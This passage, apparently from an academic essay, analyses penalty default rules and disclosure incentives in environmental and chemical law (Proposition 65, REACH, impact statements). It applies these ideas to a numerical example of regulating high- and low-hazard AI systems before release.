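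For the AI developer, the altering rule is whatever "establishes the risk". If a signed statement is enough, every developer will sign one and the ban becomes a formality. If the regulator demands a certainty that no test can provide, no developer can escape the ban, and society avoids the dangerous systems but loses the benefit of the low-hazard ones. Omri Ben-Shahar and John Pottow (2006), in *On the Stickiness of Default Rules*, describe the traditional worry that high exit costs may keep parties in a default they would all prefer to leave.

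Firms with bad news must also be able to leave the default. The high-hazard developer gets its 60 only if the regulator will release a firm that discloses that its system is high-hazard and shows how it will safeguard it. If the statute releases only firms that prove their product is safe, this developer gets nothing whether it discloses or not, so it has no reason to disclose and a strong reason to slant its evidence.

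Ayres's *altering penalties*, which punish people for leaving a default by a method the law disfavours, could reduce that temptation. A successful lie would be worth 100 to the high-hazard developer, compared with 60 for the truth and nothing for silence. If the only punishment for a detected lie were losing the release, the developer would gain more on average by lying whenever the regulator would catch fewer than four in ten lies. A misleading filing should therefore leave a firm worse off than filing nothing.

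### What a harsh default costs

Under a ban, a low-hazard developer can release its system only if it waits and pays for proof, so it will do both as long as the total cost is below 100. But the information saves society only 18 per system on average. Suppose that proof and delay cost each developer 25. They all disclose what they know and the regulator makes the right decision every time, but the average cost per system is 45, which is 7 more than the 38 under the permissive default.

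The rarer dangerous systems are, the cheaper proof has to be for a ban to make sense. As long as high-hazard systems make up less than 28% of the total, learning each system's type saves an average of 90 times their share, which is only 4.5 if one system in twenty is high-hazard. A ban that makes sense for a class of products with many dangerous members can therefore be wasteful when few are dangerous.

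The regulator may be causing some of the delay herself, since a ban gives her no reason to hurry. The legislature could set a deadline after which a developer may release unless she objects. That would protect low-hazard developers from a slow agency, but it would also restore the permissive default for any developer whose file she had not read in time.

Firms can respond to a harsh default by producing a great deal of text. Critics have often accused California businesses of doing this with their warnings under Proposition 65, the state's law on toxic chemicals. Suppose a developer can satisfy the regulator with a file that costs 5 to assemble and is so long that she cannot find the failed tests in it. Both types will file, so she learns nothing and releases everything, and the average cost rises from 38 to 43.

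Boardman found something similar in insurance. The doctrine of reading ambiguous clauses against insurers should make them explain their policies better, but it does not do so consistently. Policyholders are hard to inform, whatever the insurer writes. In a fair number of cases, the doctrine has widened the gap between what the insurer means and what policyholders understand, which harms policyholders.

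She also explains that insurers may not try very hard to escape the penalty because it falls on all their competitors equally and they can recover the cost from their customers. A regulator who sets a penalty for a whole industry has to allow for this. If silent developers faced the charge of 45 but could recover 20 of it through higher prices, silence would leave them with 75, and the high-hazard developer would go back to saying nothing.

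## Rules that penalise silence in environmental and chemical law

American environmental law contains several penalty defaults, though their drafters didn't use the term. *Information-Forcing Environmental Regulation* (Karkkainen, 2006) discusses five and calls them *regulatory penalty defaults*. Each sets a harsh background rule that a firm can escape if the regulator approves an alternative, and to get that approval the firm has to disclose what it knows. It may also have to find out things nobody knows yet. The miller in *Hadley* already knew his mill had stopped, but a factory may never have measured how much of its pollution the neighbours breathe.

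Most environmental rules start from a permissive default instead, so firms have the usual reasons to keep quiet while an agency builds its case for a restriction. In *Framing Rules*, Karkkainen (2008) explains that firms' incentives change once the agency proposes a rule. They then have good reason to produce data that undermine it, or to send so much material that the agency's work slows down. After the rule takes effect, they have little reason to investigate further, because new findings might reopen the matter and cost them money.

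### How California's warning law works

Karkkainen's main example is Proposition 65, which nearly two-thirds of California's voters approved in 1986. The state keeps a list of chemicals known to cause cancer or reproductive harm. Any business with at least ten employees must give a "clear and reasonable warning" to people it exposes to a listed chemical, whether customers, workers or neighbours. A business that fails to warn risks a penalty of up to $2,500 a day for each violation. Public prosecutors and private citizens can both sue, and citizens who sue keep a quarter of the penalty, according to *The Hidden Success of a Conspicuous Law* (Polsky and Schwarzman, 2020).

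A business doesn't have to warn if it can show that the exposure poses no significant risk. For a substance that causes cancer, the regulations put the threshold at one extra case per 100,000 people exposed over a lifetime. For one that causes reproductive harm, the exposure must be no more than a thousandth of the level that has no observable effect.

The business has to prove that it is below the threshold. In one case, plaintiffs sued dentists for not warning patients that their fillings contained mercury. The plaintiffs offered no evidence that the fillings did any harm. A California appeals court held in 2001 that they didn't need to, and that the dentists had to prove the risk was insignificant.

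A factory has trouble meeting either requirement. Its managers may not know how far its emissions spread, so they can't be sure whom to warn, and a jury may later decide that a newspaper notice reached too few people. Plaintiffs have successfully challenged warnings posted at plant gates, printed in newspapers and sent by post. Proving that the risk is insignificant takes a complex assessment that an ordinary factory may not be able to carry out, and opponents can dispute the result.

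The law also gives businesses an easier way to avoid the duty to warn. California's Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA) can set a numerical exposure limit for a listed chemical, and a business that stays below the limit doesn't have to warn anyone. This gives engineers a specific number to meet in place of an open-ended legal risk. But before the agency can set the limit, it needs data on how toxic the chemical is and how people are exposed to it.

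Proposition 65 therefore gave businesses a reason to help regulators. Under an ordinary pollution law, a firm gains from delay because it can carry on as before until the agency finishes its work, but under Proposition 65 it risks lawsuits during that time. Firms and trade associations sent California's regulators large amounts of information on toxicity, exposure and disease. By 1997 the state had set nearly 300 limits without a legal challenge, working much faster than the federal agencies.

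However, a business that wants a limit also wants a high one, so it has a reason to send the studies that make the chemical look least harmful. The law got firms to give the regulator information, but she still needed her own toxicologists to judge it.

The limits are also set for chemicals, not individual factories. A factory can stay below a limit without filing anything, and Polsky and Schwarzman note that there are no reporting provisions suited to tracking the law's effects. In the AI example, this is like California learning how dangerous a kind of system is, but not which developers have built one.

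The state also hasn't set limits for many of the listed chemicals. By 2020 it had set more than 300 limits, but the list had more than 950 entries. Where there is no limit, the two sides' experts often argue over the risk in court. Researchers are still trying to fill these gaps. *Establishing Proposition 65 Safe Harbor Levels for Estragole and Methyleugenol in Cosmetics* works out levels for two chemicals by comparing them with a related one, safrole.

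Chemicals that aren't on the list remain under a permissive default. Karkkainen points out that the list can cover only what the state already knows to be harmful. A firm that privately suspects that an unlisted chemical causes cancer has no reason under this law to mention it, because listing would trigger the duty to warn.

### What happened to emissions and products

The most striking figures for the law's effect come from David Roe, who helped write the law and is cited by Karkkainen. Between 1988 and 1997, air emissions of carcinogens fell by 85% in California and by 50% nationally. Other changes in those years may also have reduced emissions, including conventional pollution limits, industry's own programmes, changing attitudes to the environment and the Toxics Release Inventory, a public federal database to which factories had begun reporting their toxic releases.

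The federal database covered the whole country, so it can't easily explain why emissions fell further in California, unless Californians made more use of it. State pollution limits might explain part of the 35-point gap. The gap is better evidence for Proposition 65 than the 85% fall is, but it doesn't measure the law's effect.

The changes to consumer products are easier to trace. Manufacturers took lead out of taps, ceramics, crystal glassware and the foil caps on wine bottles. OEHHA's *Proposition 65* (2025) adds that food companies reduced acrylamide in potato chips and french fries, and that several major soft-drink companies changed their recipes after the state in 2011 listed 4-methylimidazole, a chemical in some caramel colourings.

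Jennifer Ohayon of the Silent Spring Institute interviewed 32 business leaders at large manufacturers and retailers to find out why companies make such changes. The institute's *Companies quietly switching out toxic product ingredients in response to California law* (2025) reports that 78% of them said the law had prompted businesses to reformulate products. Of the manufacturers, 63% said it also led them to change products they sold outside California. Companies consistently said they would rather remove a chemical than put a cancer warning on the package. The interviews are good evidence about motives, but 32 people's recollections can't show how much exposure to the chemicals fell.

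Knox, Schwarzman and colleagues (2024), in *Trends in NHANES Biomonitored Exposures in California and the United States*, looked for the effect in blood and urine samples that a national health survey collected between 1999 and 2016. They tracked 37 chemicals, of which 26 were on the list by the time of the study and 11 were unlisted but closely related to listed ones. Levels generally fell across the country whether or not a chemical was listed.

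This result is hard to interpret. If manufacturers reformulate for the whole country, people in other states benefit too, and comparing them with Californians will miss much of the law's effect. But levels of unlisted chemicals also fell, so something other than listing must have contributed to the declines. OEHHA's *Informing Californians' Choices and Reducing Chemical Exposures* describes studies from 2024 and 2025 as confirming the law's positive impact, but the blood and urine data cannot establish that.

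The same data suggest that manufacturers switched to unlisted substitutes. After California listed bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, its median level in people fell by 15%, while the level of bisphenol S, a closely related chemical that was not listed, rose by 20%. These are percentages of different starting amounts, so they don't show whether total exposure went up or down. They do fit the incentive the law creates, since a manufacturer can avoid the duty to warn by switching to a substance the state hasn't yet examined.

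Silent Spring Institute's *People's exposure to toxic chemicals declined in the U.S.* discloses that money from Proposition 65 lawsuits partly funded this study. Private litigants had directed the money to the institute in place of civil penalties. Even so, the findings are not especially favourable to the law.

### Warnings on everything

Californians see Proposition 65 warnings in shops, parking garages and apartment buildings. Polsky and Schwarzman, who defend the law, say that both its supporters and its critics worry about over-warning. When coffee seemed likely to need a cancer warning, many people mocked the idea, and the state exempted coffee.

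The law penalises a missing warning but not a needless one. A business unsure whether it exceeds the threshold can test its product or put up a sign with state-approved wording. For the owner of a parking garage, the sign costs almost nothing and is unlikely to drive customers away. Garages with very different levels of exhaust then display the same words, which is the kind of pooling a penalty default is supposed to prevent. Since 2018 the approved wording has had to be more specific about the chemicals involved.

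A food company sees the choice differently because it fears that a cancer warning will hurt sales. The fear may be exaggerated. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, a sceptical article in the *California Law Review*, finds that the warnings have done little to inform consumers or change their behaviour. But it says Proposition 65 has succeeded in getting toxic chemicals out of products, more because of the threat of litigation than the public's reaction.

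That threat is considerable. By 2017 the law had produced more than 5,000 lawsuits and more than 22,000 notices of intent to sue. One legal handbook estimates that businesses have spent perhaps $1 billion on compliance, but Polsky and Schwarzman note that the handbook gives no source for the figure.

Other states have been reluctant to follow California. Attempts to pass similar laws failed in Ohio, New York, Massachusetts, Illinois and Texas, although New York later adopted a law on toxic chemicals that shares some features with Proposition 65.

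### Landfills, habitats and impact statements

Three of Karkkainen's other examples put the pressure on different parties.

| Default | Who wanted to escape it | What it drew out |
|---|---|---|
| No burial of untreated hazardous waste after fixed dates | The federal agency and the waste industry | Treatment standards, and the technical data behind them |
| No damage to the habitat of endangered species | Landowners and developers | Surveys of land and wildlife, and conservation plans |
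| A full environmental impact statement for any project with significant effects | Federal agencies | Changes to projects, and short reports saying the effects would be insignificant |

The rule on hazardous waste dates from 1984. Congress had lost patience with the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which had done very little about disposal standards for a decade. Congress set dates after which nobody could put particular categories of waste in landfills without first treating them to an EPA standard, and the EPA hadn't written those standards yet. If the agency missed a date, firms would have nowhere legal to put that waste, and the disruption would spread through the economy. Lawyers call this kind of deadline a *statutory hammer*.

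It worked well. The EPA finished the standards on time for every category of waste, and the disposal industry had a strong reason to supply data and not obstruct the process. Karkkainen contrasts this with laws that automatically grant a permit if the agency misses its deadline, an outcome the agency may be content to accept.

The history of habitat conservation plans shows that a harsh rule with a way out is not enough if nobody expects the rule to be enforced. The Endangered Species Act of 1973 forbids people to harm listed animals, and the government reads this to include damaging their habitat. In 1982 Congress added a way out by letting landowners get a permit if they submitted an acceptable conservation plan. It did so after developers near San Francisco offered to restore butterfly habitat in exchange for permission to build on part of it.

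For years hardly anyone did. A plan was expensive, approval was uncertain, and a landowner who quietly went ahead would probably escape notice.

That changed in the 1990s, when Bruce Babbitt, the Secretary of the Interior, used the listing of a small songbird, the California gnatcatcher, to put development across a large part of southern California at risk. Landowners and local governments then agreed to negotiate. By September 2001 the government and landowners across the country had negotiated more than 360 plans covering 30 million acres. To get approval, landowners had to provide species counts and details of vegetation, habitat needs and threats, which federal officials could hardly have collected for every property. Some of the southern California landowners thought the process looked like extortion, and Karkkainen concedes that the difference is slight.

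Environmental impact statements became a penalty default by accident. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires a federal agency to write a detailed statement before it does anything that will significantly affect the environment. Congress expected the statements themselves to improve decisions. But a statement typically costs several million dollars and takes eighteen months to three years, so agencies try to avoid writing one. They wrote about 2,000 a year in the early 1970s and about 500 a year by the 1990s, including drafts. Instead, they issue a shorter document in about 50,000 cases a year, finding that the project will have no significant impact.

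An agency can often reach that finding by changing the project, for example by adding measures to limit the damage. Karkkainen sees the fall in full statements as good initial evidence that agencies have learned to avoid them, and argues that the environment has benefited. But the law does not clearly oblige an agency to carry out the measures it promises, and usually nobody checks whether they worked. We therefore can't tell from the numbers whether the projects improved or only the drafting of the reports did. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* warns that the law may encourage agencies to produce limited and skewed information, because a thorough investigation might uncover a significant effect and trigger the full statement.

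### Two laws on chemicals

For decades, American law gave chemical manufacturers good reason not to find out whether their products were hazardous. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 did not require them to generate toxicity data, as Michael Wilson of the University of California, Berkeley, complains in *California Out in Front*. A firm that paid for voluntary tests might get results that it had to disclose and that could bring closer regulation. Karkkainen reported in 2008 that the EPA's inventory contained 82,000 synthetic chemicals, of which only a small fraction had ever undergone even basic toxicity screening.

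The original act also let a manufacturer start producing a new chemical if it notified the EPA and the agency did nothing within 90 days. Since Congress reformed the act in 2016, the manufacturer has had to wait for the agency to reach a finding. The reform was also meant to increase data on chemicals already in use and to widen the EPA's safety reviews, according to *Identifying Chemical Groups for Biomonitoring*. Polsky and Schwarzman wrote in 2020 that it had not yet brought meaningful protection and that some people doubted it ever would. Four years after the reform was too early for a final judgement.

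The European Union went further with REACH, its regulation on the registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals, which came into force in 2007. People often sum up its central principle as "no data, no market". Manufacturers and importers must collect information on a substance's hazards and safe handling and register it with the European Chemicals Agency. The duty covers old chemicals as well as new ones. The EU phased it in, beginning with the largest volumes and the most toxic substances, and by 2018 it was to cover every substance that a firm made or imported in quantities above one tonne a year.

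A firm may also need authorisation for the most worrying substances, such as those that cause cancer or build up in the body. To get it, the firm has to show that it controls the risks adequately and that the benefits of continued use outweigh the remaining risk. This gives the firm a reason to find and report the safest ways of using its product, since they may save it from a wider restriction.

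An American producer could keep selling an existing chemical it had never tested, while a European producer without the data to register one risks losing the right to sell it. Unlike Proposition 65, REACH doesn't depend on a list of known hazards, so a firm can't escape the duty to provide data just by switching to a less-studied substance.

Writing just after REACH came into force, Karkkainen thought it too early to say how it would work in practice. He expected it to add to knowledge about chemicals but foresaw two problems. The agency would receive so much material that it might fall behind or review the files only cursorily. And once it had cleared a substance, the firm would have little reason to keep investigating. Both problems arise after the firm has filed, when the threat of losing market access is no longer immediate.

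### When firms produce information and when they produce paper

The rules that drew out useful information made firms depend on something the regulator could produce only with good data. California's businesses needed exposure limits to avoid lawsuits, and the waste industry needed treatment standards to avoid a ban, so sending useless data would not have helped either of them. By contrast, a parking-garage owner needed only a sign, and a federal agency needed only a document finding no significant impact, so neither had to disclose much about the hazard.

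Disclosure rules that attach no consequence to what firms report have also produced a lot of paperwork. Factories covered by the Toxics Release Inventory have to report their releases, but nothing they report changes what the law requires of them. Reported releases fell by 58% between 1988 and 2005. Karkkainen credits the inventory with prompting many firms to cut pollution voluntarily. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* cites later studies that attribute most of the apparent fall to "paper changes", such as sending waste elsewhere instead of releasing it on site. Early checks found that actual releases could be up to two and a half times what firms had reported. The later studies are the better guide, because a fall in reported releases doesn't by itself show that factories polluted less.

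The penalty also has to be one the regulator could impose in practice. Under the Clean Air Act, the EPA must write a pollution plan for any state that fails to produce an acceptable one. Most states have written their own. But critics doubt that the EPA could take over from many states at once, and the agency relies mainly on the states' data to review their plans. A state can therefore submit an optimistic forecast with little fear of the consequences.

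A regulator who bans products without a file has the same difficulty if she can't read the files closely. Suppose the AI developer can submit a thin file for 5 or a thorough one for 25. A thin file gets the system released without the safeguard unless the regulator rejects it, in which case the developer gets nothing. A thorough file leaves a low-hazard developer with 75, so it does better with a thin file unless she rejects at least one thin file in five. A high-hazard developer that submits a thorough file must also pay for the safeguard. That leaves it with 35, so it will choose a thin file unless she rejects at least three in five. If she has time to examine only one file in ten, both types of developer will send thin ones, even though the penalty for sending nothing is a complete ban.

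## Inferring from silence, and getting the firm to test

A regulator who cannot read every file may still learn something from firms that disclose nothing. If firms with good news can prove it, a firm that stays silent probably has none. That inference gives firms with the next-best news a reason to disclose, and the firms that remain silent then look worse. In theory this process, called *unraveling*, can reveal everything firms know without any duty to disclose, but it assumes that they have run the tests.

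### How silence gives a seller away

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates the argument with boxes of apples. Each box holds between zero and 100 apples. The seller knows how many, and the buyer can count them after paying. The seller may say nothing or make a vague statement such as "at least six", but he is not allowed to lie.

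Suppose there are many sellers, with every number of apples from 0 to 100 equally common, and nobody labels a box. Buyers will pay for 50 apples, the average. Every seller with more than 50 does better by labelling the box. Once those sellers have done so, the unlabelled boxes hold 25 apples on average, so sellers with more than 25 label theirs too. The average falls again, and the process stops only when the unlabelled boxes are empty.

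Grossman's own version needs only one seller and a buyer who draws inferences from what he says. If the seller says "at least six", the buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". If he says nothing, she concludes that there are none. He therefore does best to state the true number. Grossman deliberately chose a hard case, a monopolist who will never see the customer again, and even this seller cannot mislead her. If lying is illegal, then, a law that compels disclosure adds nothing.

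Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for "games of persuasion", in which an interested party chooses which facts to show a decision-maker. His examples include a regulated firm facing its regulator. The decision-maker assumes that anything the interested party withholds is very unfavourable, an attitude Milgrom called "extreme skepticism", and the interested party can do no better than disclose everything.

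Both results rest on strong assumptions. The buyer must be able to check what the seller tells her. She can weigh a diamond, but she can't check a doctor's claim to be the best in the world. Disclosing and checking must also cost almost nothing. Finally, the buyer must know that the seller has the information. Milgrom's main model even assumes she can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggested a way to model a seller who can hide how much he knows, but did not pursue it.

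He did relax the assumption that the buyer can take in everything. If she can absorb only a few pieces of data, the seller shows her the most favourable ones. Farina and colleagues later saw senders do much the same in the laboratory.

### Giving low-hazard developers a reason to start

Under a permissive default, unraveling need not begin. Grossman's seller earns more for every extra apple he can prove, but a low-hazard AI developer already earns its full 100 by saying nothing, because the regulator's decision has only two outcomes and the average developer gets the better one.

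The regulator could try to start the process by threatening to treat every silent developer as high-hazard and require the safeguard. But if they all stayed silent anyway, she would face the original mix, in which only a fifth of the systems are high-hazard. Carrying out the threat would then raise the average cost from 38 to 48, so developers who understood this might not believe her.

A small reward solves the problem. Suppose every developer has tested its system, proof is free, and the regulator refunds a fee of 1 to any developer that proves its system is low-hazard. Low-hazard developers now earn 101 by disclosing and 100 by staying silent, so they disclose. Only high-hazard developers stay silent, so the regulator wants to require the safeguard for every silent developer. The average cost falls to 20, the same as if she had known every developer's type from the start.

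By then the refund hardly matters, because a low-hazard developer that stayed silent would have to install the safeguard and would lose 40, which is a much stronger reason to disclose. The refund is there to get the first firms to disclose, so that the regulator is justified in suspecting the rest.

If developers incur a cost to prove low hazard, the reward has to cover it. At a cost of 5 per developer, proof costs an average of 4 per system, because only the 80% of developers with low-hazard systems provide it. That leaves a net saving of 14 per system, out of the 18 that full information would save. The reward must also go only to developers who prove low hazard, or high-hazard developers would claim it too.

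### Firms that have nothing to disclose

A firm may be silent because it never ran the test, rather than because it is hiding the result. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) asks why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would change the share price but not the company's future earnings. One answer is that investors can't be sure the manager has a forecast to release. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) develops this answer. Investors who hear nothing can't tell whether the manager is ignorant or has bad news, so managers disclose only some of their information.

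Suppose half the sellers have never counted their apples. Buyers will then pay for about 41 apples in an unlabelled box. Of every 100 sellers, 50 haven't counted and have 50 apples on average. About 21 have counted, found fewer than 41 and said nothing, and they average about 21 apples. Together, the unlabelled boxes average 41. Sellers who have counted more than 41 label their boxes, while buyers can't tell those who have counted fewer from those who haven't counted. Even if only one seller in ten hasn't counted, buyers will pay for about 24 apples in an unlabelled box, so a seller who knows he has ten apples still gains by keeping quiet.

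In the AI example, suppose that low-hazard and high-hazard developers are equally likely to have tested, and that the regulator pays the small reward for proof. Low-hazard developers that have tested will submit proof. The silent group then consists of high-hazard developers that have tested and developers of both types that haven't. The regulator should require the safeguard for this group if more than 28% of it is high-hazard.

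| Developers that have tested | High-hazard share of the silent group | Best rule for the silent group | Average cost per system |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | No safeguard | 38 |
| 25% | 25% | No safeguard | 38 |
| 36% | 28% | Either | 38 |
| 50% | 33% | Safeguard | 34 |
| 80% | 56% | Safeguard | 25.6 |
| All | 100% | Safeguard | 20 |

The share of silent developers with high-hazard systems passes 28% only when more than about 36% of developers have tested. Out of 100 developers, the 20 with high-hazard systems are always silent. They make up more than 28% of the silent group only if it has at most 71 members, so at least 29 of the 80 low-hazard developers (about 36%) must have tested and come forward.

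The regulator can't see how many developers have tested, so she has to act on what she believes. If she thinks a quarter have tested, she leaves silent developers alone, and those that know their systems are high-hazard release them without the safeguard. If she thinks half have tested, she requires silent developers to install the safeguard, and two-thirds of those that must install it have untested low-hazard systems.

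A developer that hasn't tested would like to prove it, so that nobody assumes it is hiding bad news. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, assume that it can't do this by hiring an auditor, because an auditor can't discover everything the firm knows. A government has a better chance of finding out, since it can compel testimony under oath and back its subpoenas with criminal penalties. This suggests that the regulator should ask developers what tests they have run as well as what they found. A developer with bad news could then no longer pass as untested without lying, and the regulator would have some evidence about how suspicious to be.

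Timing makes silence even harder to interpret. *Not Only What But also When* extends Dye's model to a manager who may learn two things at different times, and uses drug trials as an example. A company does not have to publish a trial result promptly, and when deciding whether to publish, it must consider what it may learn next. If it says nothing in a given month, it may have no result, have a bad one, or be waiting for another. A fixed filing date at least rules out the last explanation.

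### Whether people are suspicious enough

Unraveling also requires the person who hears nothing to draw the right conclusion. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in the laboratory. A sender saw a number from one to five and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing. A receiver then guessed the number, earning more for an accurate guess, while the sender earned more for a high one. Receivers knew that the sender had seen the number, and disclosure was free, so the theory predicts that senders will reveal every number except perhaps a one.

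Senders revealed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence and guessed too high, at least when they did not get repeated feedback. Jin and colleagues also asked the players what they expected. How much senders withheld was closely related to how they thought receivers would react, and their expectations were accurate on average. The senders who kept quiet therefore expected receivers to give them the benefit of the doubt, and were not simply confused.

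The receivers in Farina and colleagues' more recent experiment were also too optimistic, although the senders chose among several pieces of evidence. The two experiments were quite different, so their agreement is some reason to think the mistake is common. Neither shows how a professional regulator with a staff and a file on each company would behave.

Field evidence supports the same conclusion. Alan Mathios's study of American salad dressings, which Polinsky and Shavell cite, covers the period in the 1990s when nutrition labels became compulsory. Before then, every low-fat dressing in his data carried a label and most of the fattier ones did not, as the theory predicts. Unraveling had started, but it was far from complete, because the fattiest dressings lost market share once they had to carry labels. If shoppers had already assumed the worst about unlabelled bottles, they would have learned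 nothing new from the labels.

A regulator of AI would get little feedback that might correct this mistake. In the running example, 85% of high-hazard systems never cause an accident even without the safeguard, so a regulator who trusted their developers would usually seem to have been right.

She can also err in the other direction. If 80% of developers have tested, but she treats the silent ones as average and leaves them alone, the cost per system stays at 38 when it could have been 25.6. If only 25% have tested and she wrongly requires the safeguard for the silent group, the cost is 41 when it could have been 38. With these numbers, the extra cost of trusting too much is about four times that of suspecting too much.

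A statute could require the regulator to treat any developer without test results as high-hazard, rather than leaving the inference to her intuition. This would turn the inference into a kind of penalty default. It would also make her threat credible, because she would have to carry it out.

### When a duty to disclose discourages testing

If firms hide bad test results, a regulator can require them to hand over all their results. But a firm can comply with that duty by running no tests, as American chemical manufacturers could under the 1976 act.

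Suppose the AI developer does not yet know its system's type and a test would reveal it. If it doesn't test, the regulator treats the system as average and lets it go ahead without the safeguard, so the developer earns 100. If it tests and must disclose the result, it has an 80% chance of earning 100 and a 20% chance of having to install the safeguard and earning 60, for an average of 92. The developer would therefore skip the test even if it were free, and would pay up to 8 to avoid it.

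Polinsky and Shavell analyse this trade-off for firms whose products may harm their customers. Each firm can pay to learn how dangerous its product is, and the cost differs from firm to firm. Customers buy less of a product the more dangerous they think it is. If disclosure is voluntary, a firm that has learned its product's risk reveals it only if the risk is lower than customers assume when a firm is silent. Otherwise it stays silent, and customers cannot distinguish it from a firm that never tested.

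In this model, a duty to disclose makes information less valuable to the firm for two reasons. The firm can no longer hide a bad result. It also no longer looks suspicious if it doesn't investigate, because customers know it would have had to publish any result it had. So fewer firms investigate.

Customers gain from the duty because they learn everything the informed firms know and stop being unfairly wary of the uninformed ones. But customers also lose, because some firms that would have investigated and found good news no longer investigate. Polinsky and Shavell prove that either effect can be larger, but they could not find a simple condition that a lawmaker could use to predict which it will be.

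They expect firms to investigate too little under a duty to disclose, because a firm usually keeps only part of the benefit of better information. When the demand curve is a straight line, for example, the firm's gain is exactly half of society's. Letting firms keep quiet about bad results can partly make up for this by making investigation more profitable.

The AI developer has even less reason to test than the firms in their model. Those firms can adjust their prices to good or bad news, so information is always worth something to them, even under a duty to disclose. Under a permissive default, the developer gains nothing from good news and loses 40 from bad news.

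Shavell's *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994) is more favourable to a duty on sellers to disclose. It distinguishes information that raises the value of the thing sold from foreknowledge, which only tells one side sooner what the thing will be worth. Shavell found that voluntary disclosure gives people too much reason to acquire information, since a seller who can publish good news and withhold bad news may pay for an investigation that does society no good. In his model, it is therefore desirable to require sellers to disclose. Buyers are different, because they may not look for socially useful information unless they can keep it to themselves.

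*Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* replies that this favourable result for sellers depends on both sides knowing equally little before anyone investigates. Owners often know more from the start about what they are selling. When they do, mandatory disclosure no longer gives the ideal outcome, and voluntary disclosure is sometimes better. AI developers also tend to have some idea of what a test will find, and those with the worst suspicions have the most reason not to run it.

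Both views make sense in the running example, depending on what happens to developers without results. The next table shows what a developer that doesn't know its type can expect to earn, before paying for the test.

| Rule | Without the test | With the test | Most it would pay for the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure is voluntary; silent developers are free to release | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Developers must disclose results; untested ones are free to release | 100 | 92 | Would refuse a free test |
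| Silent developers must install the safeguard | 60 | 92 | 32 |
| Developers pay for all accident losses | 62 | 80 | 18 |
| No release without a test | 0 | 92 | 92 |

The test saves society 18 on average. Under the first two rules, the developer would pay nothing for the test, so it learns too little. If silent developers have to install the safeguard, the developer would pay up to 32 for the test, because a good result spares it the safeguard's cost of 40. It would therefore buy a test that cost 25, even though that is more than the test saves society, which is Shavell's problem of excess.

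The regulator's belief about how many developers have tested can also be self-fulfilling. If she believes that few have, she doesn't require the safeguard for developers that stay silent, so nobody has a reason to test. If she believes that most have, she requires it for silent developers, and every developer that can test for less than 32 does so. A regulator who starts out believing that few have tested could be stuck with untested systems for a long time, even though the test is cheap.

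Liability aligns the developer's interest with society's in this example. A developer that has to pay for every loss its system causes bears the full expected cost, which is 38 without the test and 20 with it, so it will pay up to 18 for the test. It also has no reason to hide the result, because installing the safeguard in a high-hazard system would be in its own interest.

Polinsky and Shavell reach a similar conclusion for product safety. Under strict liability, a firm pays for harm however careful it was. Customers know they will be compensated, so they don't need to know the risk, and it makes no difference whether disclosure is compulsory. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it took too little care. It therefore takes just enough care to avoid paying, and its incentives to investigate and disclose are much the same as with no liability.

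All this assumes that the firm can pay for the losses it causes. An AI developer with assets of 100 that causes a loss of 1,000 will pay only a tenth of it, so its expected liability for a high-hazard system without the safeguard falls from 150 to 15. It would rather risk that than spend 40 on the safeguard, whatever a test showed.

### Requiring the test

The regulator can avoid the problem by making a test a condition of release. The developer then earns 92 less the price of the test if it tests, and zero if it doesn't, so it will test if the price is below 92. A duty to disclose the results no longer discourages testing, because the developer can't escape the duty by staying ignorant.

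The developer will pay up to 92 for something worth 18 to society, so the regulator has to judge for herself, as with any ban, whether the requirement is worth its cost. Polinsky and Shavell agree that a duty to disclose would do no harm if the government could regulate testing perfectly, but they doubt that regulators know enough to do so. A regulator would have to know, among other things, what testing costs each firm.

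She also has to specify the test. American rules require bicycle makers to test their brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not with a heavier one, and don't require them to test how long the cables last. Mattress makers have to expose their products to a flame of a set strength for 30 minutes, but don't have to find out whether the smoke is toxic. A manufacturer can comply with either set of rules and still not know about an obvious danger. Polinsky and Shavell use these rules to show how limited the regulation of testing is.

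If the rule let the AI developer choose the test, the developer would prefer a less accurate one. Suppose a weak test recognises only half of high-hazard systems and passes the rest. The developer expects 96 from the weak test and 92 from the accurate one. The average cost to society is 29 with the weak test, compared with 38 without any test and 20 with the accurate one. If the regulator took every pass as proof of low hazard, one in nine systems that passed would be high-hazard.

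### Learning from a trial release

An adequate test may be impossible to design before release, because some harms appear only when people use the product. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study a regulator who can allow an AI system's full release at once or first restrict it to a limited number of users. After a limited release, she looks at the results and decides whether to approve the system or have it withdrawn.

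Their model has two periods and a single developer. A system can harm its own users and other people. At the start nobody knows how harmful it is, but the developer is at least as optimistic as society, and the regulator can't observe how optimistic the developer is. Each side keeps its initial view until new evidence arrives. A trial produces public evidence with a probability that rises with the number of users, and the first users add the most. For example, if a trial with 10,000 users were certain to reveal how harmful the system is, one with 2,500 might have a 50% chance and one with 100 a 10% chance. The regulator can reverse any release after the first period.

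Left alone, the developer releases too much. It weighs what users will pay against the harm it expects to suffer itself, which is at most one household's share. The socially best rule counts everyone:

*u* − *i* ≥ (*N* + *χ*)*e*

Here *u* is the benefit to each user, *i* the expected harm to that user, *N* the number of households and *e* the expected harm that one person's use does to each household. *χ* is one if the developer also suffers from the harm and zero if it doesn't. If the inequality holds, the system should go out to everyone at once. Otherwise the regulator should order a trial. The best size for the trial rises with the expected gain from a better-informed decision later and falls with the net harm that each extra user causes in the meantime.

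Economists would usually recommend taxing the developer for the harm. If the developer and society agree about the risks, a tax equal to the actual harm works perfectly. If the developer is too optimistic, it expects to pay little tax and releases anyway. In the running example, a high-hazard developer that sincerely put the chance of an accident at 3% instead of 15% would expect to pay 30 in tax, so it would not spend 40 on the safeguard.

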